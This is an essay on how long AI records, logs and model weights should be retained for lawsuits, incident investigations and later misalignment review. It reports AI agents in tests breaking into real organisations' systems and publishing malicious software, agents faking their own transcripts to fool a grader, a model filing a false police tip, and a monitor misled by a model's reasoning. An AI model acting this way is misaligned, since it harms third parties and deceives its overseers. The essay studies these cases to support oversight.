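The newest federal document for companies is a memorandum that the Department of Justice (2026) released on 3 December. It guides prosecutors in evaluating a company's compliance programme, and their evaluation can affect whether they bring charges. The memorandum uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, as a presidential order from September requires.

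The US Department of Justice (DOJ) tells prosecutors to ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed, decided and did around its AI, what warnings there were, and what the system did. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes the price in a supplier contract, emails the supplier and books the order overnight, without any employee taking part. If the deal later looks criminal, prosecutors will want to know what the company had told the agent to do. They may also ask whether independent staff could reconstruct the agent's actions across several systems and outside companies.

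The memorandum specifically addresses zero data retention, in which a model provider doesn't store prompts and outputs after processing them. Prosecutors are to ask whether choosing it was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence. A company would probably have little to explain if it made this choice for a tool that polishes emails. The choice would be much harder to defend for an agent that can move money, unless the company kept its own log. Robinson considers it an open question how prosecutors will treat retention choices made to comply with privacy law.

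The memorandum "creates no new legal obligations" for companies and prescribes no record-keeping procedure, as Smalley reported in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (2026), so it does not specify how long to keep records. The government has five years to bring charges for most federal crimes and ten for bank fraud. Under the False Claims Act, which the memorandum also mentions, it can in some cases sue a hospital for overbilling Medicare ten years afterwards. These deadlines suggest that a company that wants to give prosecutors a reliable account should plan to keep its records for at least five years, and longer in banking and health care.

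The word "reliable" may matter as much as the number of years. Prosecutors could reasonably doubt a log that the company was able to edit, and a timestamp from an outside authority would help reduce that doubt. But the memorandum leaves the company to work out how to make its logs reliable.

### Employment and state rules

Federal anti-discrimination rules require most private employers to keep job applications and other personnel records for one year after making the record or the decision about the person, whichever is later. If someone files a discrimination charge, the employer must keep the relevant records until the case is over. These rules are much older than AI hiring tools, but they apply to employers that use such tools.

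California requires employers to keep employment records for four years, and since October 2025 its rules have expressly covered "automated-decision system data". This includes a hiring tool's inputs and outputs, and any data used to adapt the tool to a particular employer. If software rejected a job applicant in California on 1 March 2031, the employer would have to keep the data until at least 1 March 2035. The EU's minimum retention period for a similar tool's log would end on 1 September 2031.

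California's privacy rules require businesses to write a risk assessment before they use automated technology for significant decisions about people. A business must keep each assessment for five years after completing it, or for as long as it continues the data processing, whichever is longer. Colorado's 2024 AI law required companies to keep their impact assessments for three years after they last deployed the system, but legislators postponed the law before it took effect.

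An assessment can show what a company expected a system to do, but not what the system did to a particular applicant. California's employment rules come closer to requiring the records an applicant would need, but they don't clearly require the employer to preserve the exact version of the software, and they don't require proof that nobody has changed the data.

### What financial regulators ask for

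Financial regulators have long required firms to protect records as well as keep them. Under Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), stockbrokers must keep order records and business communications for three years and their main account books for six. From 1997, brokers who stored these records electronically had to use storage that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since 2023 they have been able to use ordinary storage instead, if the system keeps a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion. The trail must identify who made each change and allow the firm to recreate the original record.

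Unerasable storage would have kept the newborn's original weight of 1.2 kg when the database upgrade rounded it to 1 kg, and an audit trail would have recorded both values.

The EU's investment services law, MiFID II, requires firms to keep records of transactions and client communications for five years, or seven if a regulator asks. Its detailed rules require firms to store records so that a regulator can reconstruct each key stage of a transaction and see what a record contained before any correction. Firms must also prevent any other changes to the records. EU rules also require high-frequency traders to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of universal time, which lets regulators put orders from different firms in sequence.

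These rules still rely heavily on the firm, because they do not require it to send a hash to an outside timestamp authority. But they make later changes much harder to hide than the AI Act does.

The AI Act also requires financial institutions that are subject to EU internal governance rules to keep their AI logs and technical documentation with the records they already hold under financial law. A bank's credit-scoring log may therefore be kept longer and protected better than the newborn's log, depending on which financial law applies.

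| Record | Minimum period | Event that starts the period | Must integrity be provable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of high-risk AI (AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6)) | Suited to the system's purpose, at least 6 months | Not stated, presumably the writing of the log | No |
| Documentation of high-risk AI (AI Act, Article 18) | 10 years | System goes on the market or into service | No |
| Documentation of medical devices (EU) | 10 years, or 15 for implants | Last device covered by the declaration goes on the market | No |
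| US federal "transitory" AI records | Until no longer needed, under 180 days | Creation of the record | Controls against alteration, but no outside proof |
| US federal "intermediary" AI records | Until the later record exists | Creation of the record | Controls against alteration, but no outside proof |
| Company records of AI use (Justice Department memorandum) | None | None | The account should be "reliable", by no set method |
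| US personnel records | 1 year | Making of the record or the decision, whichever is later | No |
| Automated-decision data in employment (California) | 4 years | Making of the record or the decision, whichever is later | No |
| Privacy risk assessments (California) | 5 years, or while the processing continues if longer | Completion of the assessment | No |
| Stockbrokers' records (SEC Rule 17a-4) | 3 or 6 years | Usually creation of the record | Yes, by unerasable storage or a full audit trail |
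| Investment firms' records (MiFID II) | 5 years, or 7 on request | Creation of the record | Yes, changes must be visible, by no set method |

### The gap in the newborn case

If six months is the appropriate period, the hospital and the manufacturer may delete the log on 1 September 2031, when the child is six months old. The parents notice the hearing loss three and a half years later. The minimum covers only six of the ninety months in which they could bring an ordinary product claim.

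The AI Act requires the documentation to be kept much longer, until 1 September 2038. The ordinary product claim expires the same day, because both periods run for ten years from the market date. The medical device rules extend the duty to keep the documentation if the manufacturer goes on selling the software under the same declaration. But if the family brings a claim for a latent injury in 2045, the AI Act won't have required anyone to keep the log or the documentation until then.

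Between 2031 and 2038, the Act guarantees a description of the software but no record of what it did. An expert in 2037 could read how the software was supposed to calculate a dose from a baby's weight, but not whether it had read the weight as 1.2 kg or 2.1 kg. The patient's chart would probably survive, since hospitals usually have to keep charts for much longer. If national law treats the software's recommendation as part of the chart, the 6 mg recommendation would survive too. The tool calls and version numbers probably would not survive.

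### Whether short minimums make sense

There are good reasons not to set a long minimum for every high-risk system. The same rule covers exam grading, hiring and border control as well as medicine, and many of the logs it covers contain sensitive data about people who will never need them. If a hospital keeps ten years of dosing logs, a single break-in can expose patient data from the whole decade. A long minimum for every system would also be harder to reconcile with data-protection law, which limits how long organisations can keep personal data without a good reason.

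Cost is a weaker reason, at least for text. If a hospital's software makes 100,000 recommendations a year and each leaves a 200-kilobyte transcript, the year's transcripts take up 20 gigabytes. Storing them for ten years at three cents per gigabyte per month would cost $72. Securing them, searching them and handing them over in lawsuits would cost far more, and video from a surgical robot would take up much more space. But storage costs alone can't justify deleting the newborn's log after six months.

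The EU rule's six months is only a minimum, so a hospital that expects late claims can keep its logs for longer if data-protection law allows it. Defenders of the rule can argue that the hospital knows its own risks better than EU legislators do. This argument is weaker because the organisations that make the choice do not bear the loss. A manufacturer with a faulty product may gain from deleting the log, and a small clinic will probably accept the software's default setting. The newborn's parents, who may need the log most, have no say and may not know that it exists.

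A better approach would keep the short general minimum and set definite, longer periods for uses where harm appears slowly. California has set a period for hiring data, and the EU could do the same for medical software, counting from the date the software goes on the market, as EU liability rules do. To limit the loss of privacy, the hospital could keep the inputs, the version, the dose and the approval, and delete the rest of the transcript. But a longer period would help the family much less if the manufacturer could edit the log during that time, so the rule should also require protection against alteration, as stockbrokers' rules have since 1997.

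## How long incidents take to discover and investigate

Investigators of an accident usually need more detail than a court does, but for less time. To explain the newborn's dose, the manufacturer's engineers would want the full record, down to every tool call, and a working copy of the same model. Once somebody notices that something went wrong, they can copy all this and keep the copy out of reach of the deletion schedule. The detailed record only has to last until then, even if the investigation takes years:

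period for detailed records = time until someone discovers the incident + time to secure a copy

Nobody knows in advance how long an incident will take to discover. Suppose another hospital finds in October 2031 that the dosing software sometimes swaps the digits of a baby's weight, and the manufacturer asks all its customers to look for earlier cases. The newborn's hospital deleted its log a month earlier, when the six-month minimum ran out, so it can't check.

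### Why the average delay misleads

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 incidents, people notice 700 after five days, 250 after sixty days, and the other 50, or 5%, after four hundred days. If logs are kept for 180 days, the logs for all 50 of the slowest cases are gone before anyone notices the incidents, even though 180 days is more than four times the average delay of 38.5 days.

Those 50 may include a large share of the serious incidents. An overdose that makes a baby visibly ill gets attention the same night, while a small error in every dose can continue for a year and reach hundreds of patients. If 40% of the slow cases are serious, but only 2% of the rest, the hospital loses the logs of 20 of the 39 serious incidents. An incident can also be discovered late because it was too trivial for anyone to care about, but it is hard to tell the trivial cases from the serious ones after deleting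 the logs.

If the hospital deletes logs after 180 days, its own statistics won't show whether that is too soon. Every incident it finds by reading logs will be less than 180 days old, so a manager who looks at the figures will conclude that 180 days is enough.

### Four break-ins that went unnoticed

Four incidents at the AI developer Anthropic in 2026 give real examples of how long incidents take to discover and investigate. Anthropic regularly tests whether its Claude models can break into computers. In these "capture-the-flag" exercises, a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a simulated network. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In seven runs, the models broke into the systems of real organisations.

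On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic started looking for similar cases involving its own models only after this disclosure. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and found three incidents the next day. At first it could reach only two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

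In August, while collecting transcripts for outside investigators, Anthropic found a batch that its first search had missed. The batch contained a fourth incident, which dated from January.

| Model | What it did | When it ran | When Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Tried eight times to give up, then entered a third party's machine and read one person's data | January 2026 | August 2026 |
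| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Mistook a real company for the fictional target and copied its user data | Between April and July 2026 | 24 July 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Between April and July 2026 | 24 July 2026 |
| Internal research model | Broke into a company's system, then recognised that the company was real and stopped | Apparently June 2026, from a date in its reasoning | 24 July 2026 |

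Anthropic found the January run in August, at least 182 days later (counting from January 31 to August 1). A developer that deleted test transcripts after 180 days would no longer have had the transcript of that run.

Four incidents are too few to estimate how common long delays are. The delays mostly reflect how long it took before anyone looked, since Anthropic found the first three within a day of starting to search. After the fourth was found, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

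### What the transcripts could and couldn't show

The transcripts let Anthropic reconstruct the incidents action by action. Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions. It reached the internet at action 30 and decided within the next 40 actions to publish its malicious package. It succeeded around action 1,400, after long attempts to get an email address and a phone number.

Working out why it did this was harder. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept calling the real internet a simulation. In its September alignment assessment, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on their statements.

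Anthropic had changed its view after running the models again. It showed new copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident, one at a time, and they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also restarted the model from chosen points in the transcript with edited evidence. Stronger signs of a real target made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did. It abandoned its original way of uploading the package only when Anthropic inserted an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

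An ordinary log of actions would not have supported this conclusion. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that a harmful action is not enough to show misalignment, because closer study of worrying behaviour has mostly revealed innocent explanations. In Anthropic's case, closer study made the behaviour look worse. Either way, investigators need the model's reasoning, the full tool results and the ability to still run the model.

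But a model's reasoning can also mislead. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning mentioned a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the activity as allowed. When Anthropic hid the reasoning from the monitor, it flagged about half. Records should therefore store the reasoning separately, so that a reader can judge the actions without it.

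Anthropic couldn't establish whether Mythos 5 really believed the internet was a simulation. Tools that interpret a model's internal activity gave weak hints of unspoken doubt, but these tools can produce false explanations. Anthropic found no single cause in the model's training, and it has made only a preliminary assessment of the January incident. Its reruns were imperfect because another model had to invent the outside systems' responses.

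Investigating an incident takes much longer than finding it. Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, an initial eight weeks for an independent investigation. In a separate case, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 test runs. This time, the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared eleven weeks after the institute's report.

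### When AI agents can reach their own records

The Hugging Face incident was discovered sooner but was harder to reconstruct. OpenAI dates the main intrusion to 11–13 July and connected it to its own models on 20 July, after Hugging Face had disclosed a break-in. Earlier signs had appeared in May, when agents in training started leaving each other messages in a shared software store. An OpenAI team saw some of this activity around the end of that month, but in early July the people in charge of incident response still didn't realise what it meant.

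METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators had roughly 1,300 transcripts, but these gave times only for the start and end of each run, so they had to estimate the times of individual actions to put them in order. They checked this method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts were also missing small pieces, partly because the agents' computing environments had reset.

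The agents wrongly expected an automated grader to check how they had solved their tasks, so they researched ways to fake their own transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts, the command recorded for some tool calls was not the one that ran. METR found only small, obvious fakes but acknowledges that a good enough fake might leave no trace in the transcript. This is a strong reason to keep a second log where the agent can't reach it, as Dai and colleagues did in their experiment.

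METR also could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. That was a reasonable safety measure, but it prevented the kind of reruns that changed Anthropic's conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so a developer must preserve the model for at least that long and give investigators a secure way to use it.

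### Recorders in aircraft and cars

Aviation has had to lengthen a recording period that was too short. Cockpit voice recorders run in a loop, recording new sound over the oldest. The first ones, in 1966, held 30 minutes. The US minimum later became two hours, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has now raised it to 25 hours for newly built aircraft.

The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) describes the incident that led to the requirement. In July 2017 an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway. They descended to 100 feet and flew over two aircraft on the taxiway before starting to climb. By the time the airline's officials learned how serious the incident was, the recorder had overwritten the crew's conversation, and investigators had no direct evidence of how the pilots made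 their decisions. The US accident investigation board listed 14 cases of overwritten recordings between 2003 and 2018, and has since counted at least 14 more investigations hindered by the same problem.

A major crash usually cuts power to an aircraft's cockpit voice recorder, so the last two hours of audio survive. After a near miss, the power stays on and the recorder keeps overwriting old audio until somebody switches it off. AI systems also usually keep running after a harmful mistake, so a log that overwrites itself will tend to lose the records of mistakes that nobody noticed at the time.

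The investigation board asked for 25-hour recorders in 2018, and large new aircraft in Europe have had to carry them since 2021, but the American rule did not come until February 2026. Cost was a poor reason to wait, since the FAA estimates that a 25-hour recorder costs at most $5,209 more than a two-hour one.

Automated cars store much less detail for much longer. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver steering. It requires the car to log when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, or starts an emergency manoeuvre. These logs can show whether a person or the software was driving, but the regulation doesn't require the car to keep the camera images that might explain why the software braked.

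Germany requires data on who was driving to be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. The longer period works well for crashes, which people notice at once. But engineers who discover a fault a year later would also want to know how often it had occurred without a crash, and those records would already have been deleted.

### How long security teams keep logs

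Computer security teams have more experience with slow discoveries, because intruders try to stay hidden. Attackers linked to Russian intelligence had broken into the American software company SolarWinds by September 2019. From March 2020, its customers, including US government agencies, received updates containing the attackers' code. The security firm FireEye discovered this in December 2020, so investigators needed logs that were fifteen months old to see how the attack began.

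After this attack, a presidential order of May 2021 called for stricter logging and required agencies to protect their logs cryptographically and check them regularly against their hashes. That August, the White House budget office told federal agencies to keep most security logs for twelve months in searchable storage and then for another eighteen months in cheaper storage. Agencies had to keep full recordings of network traffic, which take up far more space, for only 72 hours.

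The cause of an incident can be much older than the incident. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at the State Department. The department noticed within about a month. Microsoft suspected that the hackers had obtained the key after a system crash in 2021, but said it no longer had logs that could show this. A government review board later found that Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key.

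The cause of an AI incident may date back to training. OpenAI reports that the agents that set up the message board in July had trained while earlier agents were using the first one. Explaining the July attack therefore requires training records from May.

The thirty-month total retention period for federal security logs would have covered all of these delays. For AI agents with wide access to other systems, thirty months is a much better starting point than six.

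### Reporting an incident and preserving the system

The deadlines for reporting AI incidents are short, but they start only when the company learns of the incident. Article 73 of the AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report a serious incident, ten if someone has died, and two if it has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Providers of medical devices such as the dosing software instead report injuries under the EU's device rules, which have similar deadlines.

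California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition centres on injuries and catastrophic risks, so Anthropic's four break-ins probably would not have qualified. The law sets no minimum period for keeping an incident's logs.

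Article 73 requires a provider to inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This should stop the dosing software's manufacturer from patching the fault without telling them. But the rule doesn't restore a log that the hospital has already deleted, and it doesn't bind the company that hosts the language model, which could retire the old version on its normal schedule.

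A forum post, *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, recommends securing the logs, recording the model versions and documenting every prompt and output before anyone settles on an explanation. The hospital and the manufacturer should do the same for the dose calculator and everything else that affected the dose. Surrounding systems can disappear quickly. In one of Anthropic's tests, the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, while the model was still running.

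Preservation that starts at discovery also leaves the earlier period unprotected. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the attack, and by then agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the messages in any important way but can't rule it out. A trusted timestamp on that copy would not show whether they had. Similarly, if the newborn's hospital first timestamped its log when the parents noticed the hearing loss in March 2035, nobody could rule out changes during the previous four years.

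## Re-examining old records for misalignment that was missed

Unlike an accident investigation, retrospective misalignment analysis can start without a known incident. Researchers re-examine the records of an AI system that seemed to behave well, with methods or suspicions that nobody had at the time, to look for misalignment that everyone missed. They might want the newborn's log even if the child's hearing is perfect, because the same language model may have taken the same shortcut in thousands of other sessions.

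This makes the evidence horizon hard to calculate, because nobody can predict when a researcher will think of the right question. The calculation is easier for product claims, since a lawyer can work out when they expire.

### The argument for keeping records much longer

The argument for long retention runs as follows:

1. Methods for detecting misalignment improve, so later readers can find things in a record that earlier readers could not.
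2. People misread some of what AI systems did in the past, and never read most of it.
3. Old models shape current ones through training data, code and decisions.
4. Old records therefore keep their value for as long as those effects last.

Anthropic's investigation of its 2026 break-ins is good evidence that detection improves. Until then, Anthropic had not closely tracked what it now calls biased reasoning, a model's tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. To measure this, Anthropic wrote twelve scenarios that provoke biased reasoning and ran each one five times on eleven models, the oldest from the Claude 4 series. Another model graded the results from 1 (best) to 10. Most of the older models averaged between 4.5 and 5.9, and the two newest averaged below 2. Anthropic could make this comparison only because it still had the old models.

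Better methods help less if they need data that nobody kept. A tool that interprets a model's internal activity cannot work from a transcript alone. But researchers who also have the model's weights can run the old transcript back through the model and recompute that activity closely enough to study it.

The second premise also has support. Anthropic judged its break-ins to be operational failures in July and misalignment in September. Its pre-release tests had not revealed a problem this severe. A classifier that Anthropic ran over records of Claude Mythos 5's training flagged 1.7% to 3.4% of sessions, depending on the stage of training, for milder biased reasoning. In some of these sessions, the model had decided that a shortcut was within the letter of the rules.

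### The October 2026 review and the police tip

A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described smaller cases. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the break-ins.

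In a case from 18 July, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the perpetrator's description, although the website gave none. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. A monitor that only compared the model's actions with that list could easily have let the tip through.

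Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after it was sent, according to CBS News's *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". They had not known about the tip, and then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

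If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after sixty days, it would probably never have found the tip, and the police had no reason to look for it in their spam. But this case only supports keeping records for months or a few years. An argument for keeping them for decades has to depend on the lasting influence of old models.

### How long an old model's influence lasts

One model's outputs can directly shape another model's behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had a version of Claude hold conversations in which it acted out unwanted behaviours such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They then trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 3,000 of these conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and it picked up the behaviour.

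The researchers did this on purpose, and half of the conversations showed the behaviour. An old model's output normally makes up a smaller and more varied share of a new model's training data, so its influence should usually be weaker. The experiment also doesn't measure how the effect fades over several generations of models, which matters most for deciding how long to keep records.

Code and decisions can have delayed effects too. A filter that an old model wrote to choose training data may stay in use for years after the developer retires the model. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) defined sabotage risk as the risk that a model's autonomous actions contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes, and argued that its summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of this kind.

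Suppose the model behind the dosing software writes training data for a model released in 2032, which helps train a third model that hospitals use until 2042. In 2041, researchers find that the third model tends to round doses up. Ten years after the newborn's dose, they would want the first model's records to see whether the rounding began there.

This suggests keeping a model's records for as long as anyone uses a model trained on its output or important software that it wrote. But the developer would need a reliable list of these models and software, and the period might never end if every model helps to train the next. In a more practical version, the developer would keep full records for a few years and then a sample, together with the weights, and would decide again every five years or so whether the old model still matters.

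### Cost, privacy and theft

Storing weights is cheap. Llama 3.3 70B has 70 billion of them, which fill 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. At three cents per gigabyte per month, one copy would cost about $1,500 over thirty years, and a model ten times the size about $15,000.

Storing text is also affordable, but having a model read it all may not be. Anthropic's widest search for break-ins covered about 481 million transcripts. If they averaged 200 kilobytes, storing them would cost about $35,000 a year, and each would contain roughly 50,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At a dollar per million tokens, having a model read every transcript once would cost $24 million. Reading only the 9.2 million that a simple filter flagged would cost about $460,000. A developer can keep everything and read more of it when the price falls, which is itself a reason to retain the records.

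Privacy is a much stronger reason to delete old records, as it is for logs kept for lawsuits. A developer could keep records of its own tests and internal sessions for a long time, but keep only a small sample of customers' sessions, with identifying details removed. If a model misbehaves in one session in a thousand, a 1% sample of ten million sessions would still contain about a hundred examples, but it would have a 99% chance of missing an act of sabotage that occurred in only one session.

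Test transcripts can contain personal data as well. Anthropic found that, in one of the break-ins, Claude Opus 4.7 had counted 433 users of a real company's application, downloaded their email addresses and read chat histories.

The risk of theft is a serious objection to keeping weights, because a thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards. The danger shrinks as freely available models overtake the old one, but it can last for years. A developer can reduce the risk by encrypting the stored copy, keeping it offline and splitting the key among several institutions. Over thirty years some of those institutions will close or lose their part of the key, so the scheme should let, say, any three of five holders unlock the copy.

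### False alarms in a large archive

Serious misalignment may be very rare in an archive, in which case even an accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 out of 100 million transcripts show sabotage, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It would return 90 real cases and about 100,000 false ones.

A second, equally accurate detector could then check everything the first one flagged. If the two make unrelated mistakes, this leaves 81 real cases and about 100 false ones, which people can read in a few weeks. But detectors often make the same mistakes. For example, a model's claim that its surroundings are simulated could mislead both detectors. The second check should therefore use a different method, such as reading only the model's actions and not its reasoning.

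People also can't check every decision in a search this large. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not verify all the outputs of the models it used as graders, and it trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates.

Researchers who search an old archive enough times will eventually find a suspicious pattern by chance, so they should treat the first alarming result with caution. They can guard against false alarms by writing down what they are looking for before they search, and by testing any pattern on a part of the archive they have not yet opened. They can also plant known examples of misalignment to learn how many the detector misses.

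### What the weights add to a transcript

A transcript shows what a model did, in what order and with what stated reasons, but not what it would usually do. An internal research model involved in Anthropic's break-ins recognised that its target was a real company and stopped. When Anthropic restarted the model from that point many times, it backed off in only about 5.5% of the reruns, so the original transcript alone could falsely reassure a reader.

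With the weights, researchers can also rerun a model to test explanations of its behavior. Claude Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company and attacked it anyway. When researchers reran parts of that session, it acted against the real system 69% of the time. Adding evidence that the business was real made almost no difference. A notice on the system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. These results suggest that the model had wrongly assumed it had permission. A reader could have suspected this from the transcript but not confirmed it.

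To restart a model from an earlier point in a session, researchers need an exact copy of the text it could see at that moment. In long sessions, software periodically replaces older text with a summary, a step known as compaction. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 session at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers that acknowledged this fell to almost nothing after the first compaction and jumped to about 40% after the second. Researchers could not restore the model to the same state from a record that held every message but not these summaries.

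### Searching for a hidden goal

Researchers can also examine an old model without starting from a suspicious transcript. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a goal and keep it secret, and others try to find the goal. Anthropic had set this challenge for human research teams, and in July 2025 it reported that a single AI investigator working on the same model found the goal in 13% of attempts. When many AI investigators worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%.

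The keys to winning were tools for interpreting the model's internal activity, which require the weights, and tools for searching the training data by meaning. In one example, an investigator used an interpretability tool and came to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model. Anthropic had used the same game while developing the investigators, so their success rates may overstate how well they would do on other models.

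Looking inside models seemed less useful in the larger *AuditBench* experiment. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator that could only chat with the model identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity helped with only some models. The most successful tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Investigators can use this tool without understanding the model's internals, but they must still be able to run the model.

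In the same experiment, the investigator's success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%, when it could also consult the 50 most suspicious transcripts from a standard set of tests. With the transcripts, it found one behaviour, giving in to users, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17, but it found another, concern for animal welfare, in 37 instead of 60. The standard tests were mostly designed to detect high-stakes sabotage, so they left little evidence of other behaviours. An archive has the same limitation if it consists of answers to questions that people happened to ask in 2031. The investigator could always talk to the model too, so the experiment does not measure how well the investigator would have done with transcripts alone.

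### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A rerun may not reproduce the original answer, even if everything needed for it has survived. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't.

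Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by an American AI company, traces this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding drops the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. A user's answer can therefore change with the number of other people using the server.

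The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding error can change which one the model picks, and everything that follows may differ. In Thinking Machines' test, 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different answers, which all agreed for the first 102 tokens. After the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical, as *The Unseen Variable* also reports.

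Hardware can also change a model's answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found significant differences when researchers changed the number or version of the graphics chips. Models that reason at length were especially sensitive, because a small early difference can change all the reasoning that follows. A record should therefore include the chips and software that ran the model, and ideally the developer would use calculations whose results don't depend on the batch.

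In the newborn case, if the manufacturer reran the model in 2038 and got a correct dose, that would not prove that someone had forged the log. Hundreds of reruns, however, would show how often the model recommends 6 mg for this chart. Researchers with the weights can also calculate how likely the model was to produce each token in the recorded answer. If the log contains a sentence that the model would almost never write, they have reason to ask where it came from.

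### What a working copy of the environment adds

A model's behaviour also depends on the software and data around it. Anthropic built simulated versions of its break-in scenario and ran several models in them from the start, instead of restarting them in the middle of an old session. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the results may be weak evidence of how those models would act on real systems.

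Nobody could have preserved the original environment of those break-ins, because it included the live internet. The dosing software is easier to preserve. Its environment consists mainly of the chart interface, the guidelines it looks up, the dose calculator and the screen the doctor sees. Suppose the log shows that the software entered 2.1 kg into the calculator when the chart gave 1.2 kg:

| What survives | What researchers could conclude | What they still couldn't settle |
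|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | The model swapped the digits before it called the calculator. | Whether this was a rare slip or a habit |
| Transcript and weights | The model swaps digits in, say, 3% of reruns, and a clearer chart layout prevents it. | Whether the surrounding software normally catches the error |
| Transcript, weights and a working copy of the software | The whole system lets the wrong dose through in, say, 2% of runs. | What the doctor understood, and the exact calculation on the day |

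Even the last row depends on a genuine transcript. If someone had edited the chart data in the log, researchers would be testing a situation that never occurred.

### Promises to preserve weights

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all the models it had released publicly, along with any that it deploys for significant internal use from then on. The promise lasts for "at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". Anthropic called this a "small and low-cost first step". It also said it would write a report on each model when retiring it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen from other developers.

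The promise centres on released models, but misbehaviour in testing can keep a model from being released, so the promise may omit some of the models researchers would most want to examine. Two of the four break-ins involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and an internal research model. Neither was released publicly, and it is unclear whether Anthropic used them enough internally for the promise to cover them.

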